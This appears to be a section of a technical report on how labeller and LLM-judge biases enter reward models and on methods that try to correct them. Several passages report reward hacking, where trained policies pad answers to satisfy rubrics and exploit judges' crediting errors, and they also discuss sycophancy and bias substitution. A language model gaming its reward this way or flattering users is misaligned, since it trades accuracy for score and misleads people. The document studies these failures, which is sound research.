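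Developers can't easily keep the useful part of a base model's prior and discard the rest. Training on more comparisons weakens the model's arbitrary leanings, but if labellers share a bias, it also weakens the knowledge that might have corrected that bias. Stopping training early preserves both the leanings and the knowledge. In Burns and colleagues' experiments on reward modelling, stopping at the best moment recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but they could identify that moment only by checking the student against the correct labels.

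## Does feedback given in language avoid the problem?

Feedback in language lets people explain to a developer why one answer is better than another, which they can't do with a comparison, and it can keep some biases in the labels out of the reward. But people leave things out of what they write, and a person or a model still has to interpret it, so both steps can introduce systematic errors. In one experiment, training on written checklists made medical answers nearly three times as long, and language models that evaluated the answers without the checklists usually judged them worse.

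### One prompt, five kinds of feedback

A preference comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. Random error reduces this amount. If the two responses are equally likely to be better and the labeller picks correctly 84% of the time, her choice carries about 0.37 bits.

Suppose a user writes, "I left cooked rice out overnight, but reheating it will make it safe, right?" Answer A warmly agrees and adds that it is best to put rice in the fridge within an hour. Answer B tells the user to throw the rice away, because bacteria can leave a toxin that survives reheating. If a labeller picks B, the comparison won't show whether she chose it for its accuracy, brevity or directness. The table shows what feedback she could give instead.

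| Feedback | What a person supplies | What training can use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "B is better" | The pair, with B as the chosen response |
| Critique | "A is wrong, because reheating doesn't destroy the toxin" | A new answer by a language model that has read the critique |
| Edit | Answer A with the false sentence corrected | The edited answer as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one |
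| Principle | "Correct false beliefs, even if the user won't like it" | Comparisons by an LLM judge that has read the principle |
| Rubric | A list of weighted criteria for this prompt | A score for how well each answer meets the criteria |

In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles called a constitution. As TDWI (2026), an education company for data professionals, describes the method, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the constitution and revises it, sometimes several times. The model then learns to imitate the final revisions. In a second phase, it writes pairs of responses, and another model judges which response in each pair follows the constitution better.

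An edit is useful because it leaves most of the answer unchanged. If the labeller corrects only the sentence about reheating, the two versions are close to a counterfactual pair, and the reward model can't learn from them to favour A's friendly tone. But if labellers mostly edit by adding missing information, the edited versions will usually be longer, and the reward model can again learn to favour length.

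For rubrics, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a typical formula:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

A rubric for the rice question might give 5 points for saying that reheating doesn't make the rice safe, 3 for explaining the toxin, 2 for advice on storage, and 5 for not telling the user that the rice is safe. Answer B earns 13 of the 15 points, a reward of 0.87. Answer A earns only the 2 points for storage, a reward of 0.13. Whoever writes the rubric sets the weights, so the method doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula, but it depends on the writer choosing the right criteria and the judge applying them correctly.

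### The assumption about people returns

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the usual assumption about labellers extends to many other kinds of feedback, including language. They treat anything a person does or says as a noisy choice from a set of options:

P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option the person chose, the sum runs over every option c′ she could have chosen, and the grounding function ψ maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. In a preference comparison, the options are the two responses and ψ maps each response to itself, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. When someone gives an instruction, the options are everything she could have said, and ψ maps each one to the behaviours consistent with it.

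The unchosen options matter because people rely on listeners to take them into account. Jeon and colleagues use the example of a robot told not to go into the water. The robot could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. To infer that the person doesn't want this, the robot needs to know what else they might have said.

A comparison requires fewer assumptions than a critique because the developer knows which two responses the labeller saw. With a critique, the developer has to guess which criticisms she considered and what she meant by the one she wrote. Jeon and colleagues warn that a developer may be wrong about the options a person chose from when those options are unobserved, and that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

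Suppose 30% of answers contain a serious factual error, and a critic complains only about an answer's tone. A developer who assumes that critics report 90% of such errors will estimate a 4% chance that this answer contains one. If critics actually report only 40% of them, the chance is 20%. Both figures assume that critics never report an error that isn't there. A correct model of what critics notice therefore matters more when a method infers more from what they leave unsaid.

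People probably don't notice enough errors for feedback in language to avoid the problem. Hosking and colleagues' labellers reported specific types of error instead of giving only an overall preference, and they still missed more factual errors in assertive texts. Asking them for a critique would not have told them which claims were false.

People can also misreport why they chose an answer. A labeller might choose answer A because it is friendly, then write that it is more informative, because that sounds like a better reason. In Community Alignment, 40% of labellers' explanations matched none of the features that Movva and colleagues' method found in the pair of answers. Some of these labellers may have misreported their reasons, and others may have had reasons that the method couldn't detect.

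Praise is hard to interpret too. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on how its performance compared with their expectations. "Great answer" may likewise mean that a mediocre answer was better than the labeller expected. It may also just be polite. If labellers are more generous to friendly answers, taking their praise literally would systematically bias the reward model towards friendliness.

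### What language improves

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's reasons make comparisons more useful. They asked people to choose between two items and say which features had mattered, then assumed that any feature a person didn't mention was irrelevant to that choice. This let them create new comparisons by swapping unmentioned features between the items and keeping the same winner. If two mushrooms differ in poison content and size, and someone chooses the first because it is less poisonous, she should still choose it if the sizes are swapped. When a pair differs in k unmentioned features, this yields 2^k − 1 extra comparisons, or 31 if k is 5.

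In tests on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than methods that used only the choices or only the reasons, and giving reasons didn't significantly increase people's effort. In these simple tasks, the reward was a weighted sum of known features. A chatbot answer has no such list of features, and a developer can't swap the lengths of two answers without rewriting them.

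The method also depends on people giving correct reasons. Suppose a labeller picks answer A about the rice, which is long and friendly but contains a false claim, and says she chose it for its accuracy. Swapping length and tone produces three more comparisons that favour the false claim. The original comparison alone could be explained by a preference for length or tone, but the extra comparisons rule out those explanations and leave the false claim as the reason for her choice.

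Written criteria can also limit which biases a reward model can learn. *From Constitutions to Control* tested this with recommendations between two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, changing only the person's name and pronouns. It then reversed some of the preference labels that went against gender stereotypes and trained policies on the resulting data. Policies trained with conventional reward models made more stereotyped recommendations as more labels were reversed, and the bias spread to film recommendations, which weren't in the training data. Policies trained with rubric-based rewards changed little.

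The rubric helped because no criterion recorded which gender got which job, so the fitted reward had no direct way to favour the stereotype. One criterion did measure whether the model treated otherwise identical people differently. The same effect appears in research on strong models trained on weak labels, where a student filters out errors it can't represent. Rubrics offer less protection against a preference for confident or heavily formatted answers, because the reward can learn that preference from criteria that cover style and expressions of certainty. The protection would also fail if other criteria happened to correlate with the stereotyped choices.

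Language can help researchers audit comparisons that people have already made. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, search for a short list of written principles that lets a language model reproduce the choices in a preference dataset. They tried this on artificial data with known principles and on three sets of human choices, including Chatbot Arena and PRISM. If one of the recovered principles were "choose the more confident answer", a developer could see it and decide whether to keep it. The developer could not tell from the principle whether labellers valued confidence or mistook it for accuracy, because it only describes the choices they made.

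### One constitution, three readers

A written principle can express a value that labellers don't consistently act on. Anthropic's constitution discourages sycophancy, for example. But *From Constitutions to Control* found that different language models apply the same constitution differently.

The team used Claude to turn the constitution into 329 criteria, then kept the 89 that were relevant to their experiments or varied enough to be informative. In the test of sycophancy, users shared a poem or a mathematical solution and said that they liked or disliked it. For each case, a language model wrote five responses giving feedback, one for each rating on a five-point scale. It then read the whole constitution and ranked the responses by repeatedly picking the one that best fitted the constitution from those remaining.

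To turn the rankings from all their experiments into a reward, the team fitted a weight for each of the 89 criteria. They assumed that the language model picks each response with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is the Bradley-Terry model when two responses remain. So they still made the usual assumption about random error, but applied it to a language model's choices.

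They measured sycophancy by comparing each response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, so that deserved praise wouldn't count as flattery. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3, close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. The Gemma result is evidence against the claim that a written principle removes a bias, but the other two results suggest that some models can follow the principle better.

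Because the team fitted all 89 weights together, the positive weight means that Gemma tended to rank a more sycophantic response higher when the other 88 scores were equal. Some of those criteria probably overlap with sycophancy, which makes any single weight harder to interpret, and Gemma supplied both the scores and the rankings. The rubric's advantage is that the team could see and change this weight, which in a conventional reward model would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

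No labeller ranked these responses, but people's choices played a small part in writing the criteria. When the team revised the wording, they checked that each criterion still favoured the same side, on average, in HH-RLHF's human comparisons. Such a check could preserve a preference that the crowdworkers shared.

### Why rubrics produced longer answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a team at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, each with its own automatically generated rubric. Answers to the medical questions nearly tripled in length, and the rubrics' weighting may explain why. Criteria for the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for the absence of errors or other faults carried 8.6%.

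Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could be false, rambling or misleading. The rubric for the rice question rewards advice on storage, which the user didn't ask for, and has no criterion that penalises the extra length. Adding this advice to answer B raises its reward from 0.87 to 1.

Padding can raise an answer's score even when it introduces mistakes. Suppose a rubric has 25 equally weighted criteria, one of which requires the answer to contain no false statements. Suppose also that each extra claim has a 20% chance of meeting a new criterion and a 10% chance of being false. Until the first mistake, each extra claim gains 0.2 criteria and loses 0.1 on average. After that, further false claims don't lower the score because the accuracy criterion is already lost.

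During training, the medical answers went from meeting 27.6% to 42.5% of the criteria that required something to be present, but from 51.6% to 49.6% of those that required something to be absent. Three leading language models compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

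The judges without rubrics may have favoured the original model, because their instructions said that a long list with several mistakes should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. The team also did not train another model with rebalanced rubrics, so they describe the link between the weights and the longer answers as a correlation.

On HealthBench, a public test of medical conversations, the same training raised the model's score from 0.21 to 0.32. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and 76% of their weight rewards the presence of content. Doctors wrote those rubrics, so the imbalance isn't limited to machine-written criteria. People might make the same kind of systematic omission in a critique.

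### When the judge misreads the rubric

Even a complete rubric would depend on the judge that applies it. The Scale AI team compared training with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three leading models rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

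A test on fixed answers would have shown little sign of this. The weaker judge scored 76 for agreement with medical experts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the stronger one scored 80. Yet the weaker judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often across the training runs. As with reward models, a small difference in accuracy before training can become a large one once a policy learns to exploit the errors.

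Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that the judge could still award a point after the content that had earned it was deleted. Training compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt, so one undeserved point can decide whether training makes an answer more or less likely.

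*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes counting extra criteria only if an answer meets the essential ones. Answer A would then earn nothing for its storage advice, because it gets the safety question wrong. But answer B would still gain from adding the same advice, so the rule doesn't stop correct answers from growing longer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that the quality of rubric-trained answers rose and then declined on questions unlike those used in training.

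### How much training still relies on people's choices?

For mathematics and code, a developer can often check the final answer or run tests, so nobody has to judge which response is better and labellers' biases don't affect the reward. An incomplete test can still mislead training, as the two simple program tests did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Open-ended questions rarely have such checks, so developers use comparisons, principles and rubrics instead.

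Anthropic combines several of these methods, and both people and models compare responses for it. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that it aimed the later stages of training at the values in the constitution, and that it hires crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. When it published the new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible responses.

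Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, text that language models generated, and conversations from users who press a feedback button or otherwise agree to share them. It doesn't give the proportion of each, or separate people's preferences from models'. OpenAI is no more specific when it describes training data in its GPT-5.5 system card. It lists information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate, and says it uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason before they answer.

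Some public datasets contain little or no direct human feedback. People directly supplied only about 9% of the labels in the Skywork collection that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, and none of the rankings in *From Constitutions to Control*. We can't infer from these figures what the largest companies do.

The question of whether labellers' errors are random applies directly only to comparisons made by people. But a developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model to an LLM judge's comparisons assumes that the judge's errors are random too. A rubric with fixed weights avoids that assumption, but its author can still leave out something that matters. An error can also spread further with an LLM judge than with a single labeller, because a judge that misreads a principle can repeat the mistake in every comparison it makes, while a labeller who likes flattery affects only the pairs she labels.

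## Can the biases be removed without a correct model of the labeller?

Developers can reduce some biases without a correct model of the labeller, but they need other knowledge instead, such as which answers are true or how people judge a feature when nothing else differs. A correction can also replace one unwanted behaviour in a policy with another, as the length penalty described earlier did. The researchers who tested that penalty surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out this kind of side effect.

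### Giving doubtful choices less weight

The standard method treats every choice as equally reliable. *Relatively Rational* (2024) proposes an algorithm that estimates a separate β for each labeller along with the values of the options. If the labellers share values, the algorithm can infer from their choices how reliable each is compared with the others. This should help when some labellers are more careless than others, but not when most share a bias. If nine labellers in ten overrate long answers, the tenth will often disagree with the consensus, and the algorithm will tend to treat her as unreliable.

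Horter and colleagues let β vary from one choice to the next. An LLM judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the labeller's choice, and the method sets

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how steeply β falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β is 0.95 for a choice with D = 0.3 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.5.

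Lowering β gives a choice less influence on the reward model. Suppose three labellers pick the wrong answer to a question and one picks the right answer. If d is the right answer's lead in score, training looks for the d that minimises

−log logistic(β_R d) − 3 log logistic(−β_W d)

where β_R and β_W are the values of β for the right and wrong choices. The slope of this expression at d = 0 is (3β_W − β_R)/2, so the right answer ends up ahead only if β_R is more than three times β_W. No constant β can meet this condition, but values of 0.95 and 0.05 meet it easily.

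To test the method, Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases. For each question, they kept one correct answer and one that reflected the bias. Simulated labellers then chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then trained a policy against that reward model.

| Training | Correct answers from the policy |
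|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Constant β (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1) or random β | about 1.7% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% |

The simulated labellers were right 25% of the time, and the policies trained with a constant β did much worse because optimisation exaggerates a majority preference. When there were five biased choices for every correct one, training with the varying β still produced 53.5% correct answers. It also barely changed the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

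The varying β is still not a correct model of the labeller. With any positive β, the formula never predicts that a biased labeller will pick the wrong answer more often than the right one. Its probabilities also don't add up to 100%, because β depends on which answer the labeller chose. If the right answer leads by 2 points, the formula gives an 87% chance of choosing it (with β = 0.95) and a 48% chance of choosing the wrong one (with β = 0.05). The method discounts suspect evidence, so it can't put the right answer ahead if every labeller picks the wrong one.

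The improvement comes from the judge's ability to recognise the wrong answer. In a smaller experiment with 205 questions, Horter and colleagues set β according to how likely the question was to provoke a bias, regardless of which answer the labeller had chosen. The policy then got 9.4% of answers right, about the same as with a constant β (9.9%), compared with 54.6% when β reflected the chosen answer. The slope calculation explains the difference, since when both choices have the same β, the answer most labellers chose still gets the higher reward.

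The results for individual biases in the main experiment support the same conclusion. For 21 of the 29 biases, the judge identified the more biased answer more than 85% of the time, and the policy's accuracy on each rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a constant β. On the four biases where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. The team also used 20 examples with known answers for each bias to find the biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those.

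A judge this accurate could perhaps label the data itself. In the smaller experiment, the judge, a version of ChatGPT, identified the biased answer 98% of the time, so a reward model trained on its choices would have started with 98% correct labels instead of 25%. Horter and colleagues compared their method with constant and random values of β, but not with this alternative.

The method would make more sense for ordinary preference data, where many choices depend on tastes that a judge can't predict and only some involve a recognisable fallacy. The judge could discount the choices that involve a fallacy and leave the rest to people. Horter and colleagues' experiments don't show how well this would work, because they used no human labellers and every question had a known answer.

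### Adding examples in which the feature loses

Developers can also change the data without changing the labeller model. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this after comparing people with reward models on the five features discussed earlier. They took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither response had a particular feature, such as jargon, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original preference label. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some extra Chatbot Arena examples for jargon and structure.

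On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average difference between how often the models and people favoured a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table gives the changes for each feature in percentage points.

| Feature | How often reward models favour it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
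| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the biases towards vagueness and jargon clearly improved. The reward models had favoured vague and jargon-heavy answers much more often than people did, so training against these biases brought the models closer to people. People liked structured answers, such as lists, about as much as the reward models did, so training against structure probably moved the models away from people. That would be an improvement only if people's liking for structure is a mistake rather than a preference.

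The number of added examples matters too. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one response contains jargon, and that response wins 54.4% of the time, as in the Skywork sample. Adding 88 pairs in which the response with jargon loses would lower jargon's win rate to 50%. For structure, which won 65.5% of such pairs in the sample, the same correction would take 310 pairs. But 50% is the right target only if the feature makes no difference to quality and doesn't tend to appear in better or worse answers. Deciding how many pairs to add therefore requires first finding out how the feature relates to quality.

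Bharadwaj and colleagues could see where the correction had gone too far because they had asked people to judge counterfactual pairs. They needed new human judgments made under cleaner conditions, but not a theory of how labellers make mistakes. Their results may be somewhat optimistic, because GPT-4o added the features to both the training and test pairs. The reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon better than anyone else's.

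### Subtracting the bias from the score

A developer who thinks a reward model overrates length can subtract a fixed amount from the score for each character. Shinoda and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, which lowers a response's score by 1 point for every extra 1,000 characters. They also tested a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates the part of the score that length predicts and subtracts it. Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds the units inside the reward model whose activity tracks any of five features, such as length or bold type, and holds those units at typical values. The table shows the accuracy of one reward model on RM-Bench, in percent.

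| Correction | Better answer has the more attractive style | Worse answer has it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 50 | 71 |
| Length penalty | 82 | 60 | 73 |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 60 | 80 | 71 |
| Fixed units | 89 | 49 | 71 |

Huang and colleagues' method reversed the bias instead of removing it. Fixing the units did no harm, but it didn't improve this reward model's benchmark results. The length penalty gave the best overall accuracy but made the model worse at recognising a good answer that was also attractive.

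The trained policies showed a similar trade-off. Shinoda and colleagues used a smaller reward model to choose training data for a Llama policy. Adding the length penalty made the policy's answers 28% shorter. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, fell from 47% to 40%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 38% to 44%. Neither win rate shows whether the judge was right to prefer the longer answers, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty helped.

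Fein and colleagues tried to remove length from the reward model's internal representation of an answer. They averaged the model's internal activations over padded correct answers and over concise correct answers. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. For each new response with activations h, they replaced h with

h − (p·h)p

before the model calculated its score. This removes whatever part of the activations lies along the padding direction. It reduced the bias in the older reward model that favoured padding and in the newer ones that penalised it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, barely changed (70.1% before and 69.3% after). When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to school maths questions, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

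The same technique reduced the reward models' bias against uncertainty, but it didn't work for sycophancy. A direction that represents agreement with the user doesn't distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones, and Fein and colleagues couldn't make the models agree less with the wrong ones without side effects, such as less agreement with the correct ones.

### The smallest penalty on agreement

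Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by penalising agreement only when the user's belief is false. They ask for a policy that agrees with users' errors no more often than the base policy did. Of all the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. A developer can get it by training on a corrected reward:

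corrected reward(y) = r(y) − λ g(y)

λ = max(0, (1/η) log(m₁/m₀))

As before, g(y) is 1 if the response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects that belief. m₁ is the average of exp(ηr) over the base policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average over its correcting responses. If training would already reduce agreement, λ is zero and the reward does not change.

If agreeing answers always score 0.6 points higher than correcting ones, the penalty λ is 0.6 at any optimisation strength η. In other cases, λ can depend on η. In the earlier example, correcting answers score 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. The penalty is then zero at η = 1, 0.53 at η = 2 and 1.4 at η = 5, so a penalty chosen under weak optimisation would be too small under strong optimisation.

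The penalty keeps sycophancy from rising, but it doesn't undo the labellers' bias. In the earlier example where labellers add 1.6 points for agreement, the penalty keeps the rate of agreement at 30% at η = 1, whereas unbiased labels would have reduced it to 14%. The penalty also doesn't remove any sycophancy that the base policy acquired before preference training.

A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, though the rate could still rise on some prompts.

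Both versions need a detector to identify responses that endorse a false belief, and small gaps in the detector matter under strong optimisation. Suppose agreeing answers score 0.6 points higher, the penalty is 0.6, and the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten. Training at η = 5 would then raise agreement from a base rate of 30% to about 55%, compared with 30% under a perfect detector and 90% with no penalty. The detector would miss more than two thirds of the agreeing answers after training. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply their beliefs, that detectors have difficulty distinguishing neutrality from mild endorsement, and that training may exploit a detector's errors. They have not tested their penalty in training.

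### When a correction moves the bias

*Reward Bias Substitution* raises the main objection to these repairs. A reward model usually has several biases toward correlated features, so removing the reward for one feature can increase another. Its main example is the length penalty that made a small Llama model less accurate on open-ended trivia questions.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so that test showed no problem. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Before, a randomly chosen correct answer had a 72% chance of carrying higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, and this fell to 65% with the strongest penalty.

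A simplified version of the paper's mathematics shows how this happens. Suppose the features of the base policy's answers follow bell curves, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. If a correction removes a weight of w on length, the trained policy's average for any other feature changes by

−η w Cov(length, feature)

where Cov is the covariance under the base policy. If the base policy's longer answers are usually less confident, removing the reward for length makes the trained policy more confident. If its longer answers are usually more accurate, the same correction makes the policy less accurate. The table shows four base policies with η = 1 and w = 0.5. The features are in standard deviations, and accuracy is all that really matters.

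| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |

In the first row, the correction works as intended. In the second, the policy improves but becomes more confident. The third row resembles the Llama experiment. In the last, the correction removes something useful.

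A test on fixed responses can't distinguish the four rows, because the reward model and the correction are the same in all of them. Knowing the true quality of every response in the test wouldn't help, because the correlations that matter depend on the policy that will write the new answers.

The researchers also found that a correction can remove most of the overall correlation between length and score and still fail when the reward model selects answers. When they applied Huang and colleagues' method to five reward models, the average strength of that correlation across all prompts together fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy has to choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts from AlpacaEval, the four newer reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction. On school maths questions, all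 five ended up favouring longer answers, and one reward model's best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

Of the 30 papers in the survey, five proposed or tested methods that lowered true quality in at least one setting. For two of these papers, that finding comes from the survey team's re-evaluation. One of the two presents the method of Fein and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the survey, although the method improved results with four of the five reward models. Another 12 papers measured the quality of the policy's answers and reported an improvement, but didn't check enough other features to show that the bias hadn't moved to one of them. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting policies were.

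*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using the reward model before and after the correction, in best-of-N selection or a short training run, and comparing the resulting answers. The comparison should cover correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, and developers should repeat it with at least two base policies from different model families. The paper also recommends reporting how the correction changes the scale of the scores, because a larger scale has the same effect as a higher η.

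This test is practical because best-of-N selection requires no training. But it can only detect a shift towards features that someone thought to measure. It also needs a measure of true quality, which is easy to get for trivia questions but hard to get for advice about a family quarrel. Asking labellers to judge the new answers would reintroduce their biases.

The other repairs in this section would not fully pass the test. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked their reward models on fixed pairs and on RewardBench, where scores hardly changed, but didn't use them to train a policy or select its answers. Horter and colleagues did train a policy and check its answers, but it only had to answer A or B, so its answers could not become wordier or more flattering.

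### What takes the place of the labeller model

Correcting the reward can have the same effect as correcting the labeller model. Suppose labellers overrate every extra 100 words by b points. With enough data, an ordinary reward model learns the true reward plus b points per 100 words. The developer can subtract this bonus afterwards with a length penalty, or include it in the Bradley-Terry formula before fitting the scores, and will get the same reward either way. Both methods require the developer to know b, which can't be determined from comparisons alone.

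Errors that the reward model itself adds can be corrected without a model of the labeller. In the counterfactual tests, people disliked jargon but the reward models tolerated it, so a perfect account of people's mistakes would not have explained the bias. Extra training examples largely fixed it. This is the best evidence that some biases can be removed without a theory of human irrationality, although the researchers still had to ask people what they preferred.

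Errors that most labellers share are harder to bypass. Horter and colleagues' simulation shows that these errors can do a lot of damage when a developer treats them as random, at least when they outnumber correct choices by three to one. But the method that repaired most of the damage used a poor model of the labeller and a good judge of the answers. For questions with known answers, it seems more useful to find out which choices are wrong than to model exactly how people make mistakes.

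Sycophancy is harder to remove than padding without knowing which answers are true. A developer can safely discourage padding whether or not an answer is true, but discouraging agreement makes answers worse when the user is right. Shapira and colleagues' penalty works only if something can detect the user's mistake, and labellers are most likely to reward agreement with mistakes that are hard to detect.

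Accurately modelling one labeller error would not stop the policy from exploiting another. If a developer modelled labellers' preference for length perfectly but ignored their preference for confidence, the reward model would still overrate confidence, as it would with a perfect length penalty. The policy's answers could again become shorter, more confident and less accurate.
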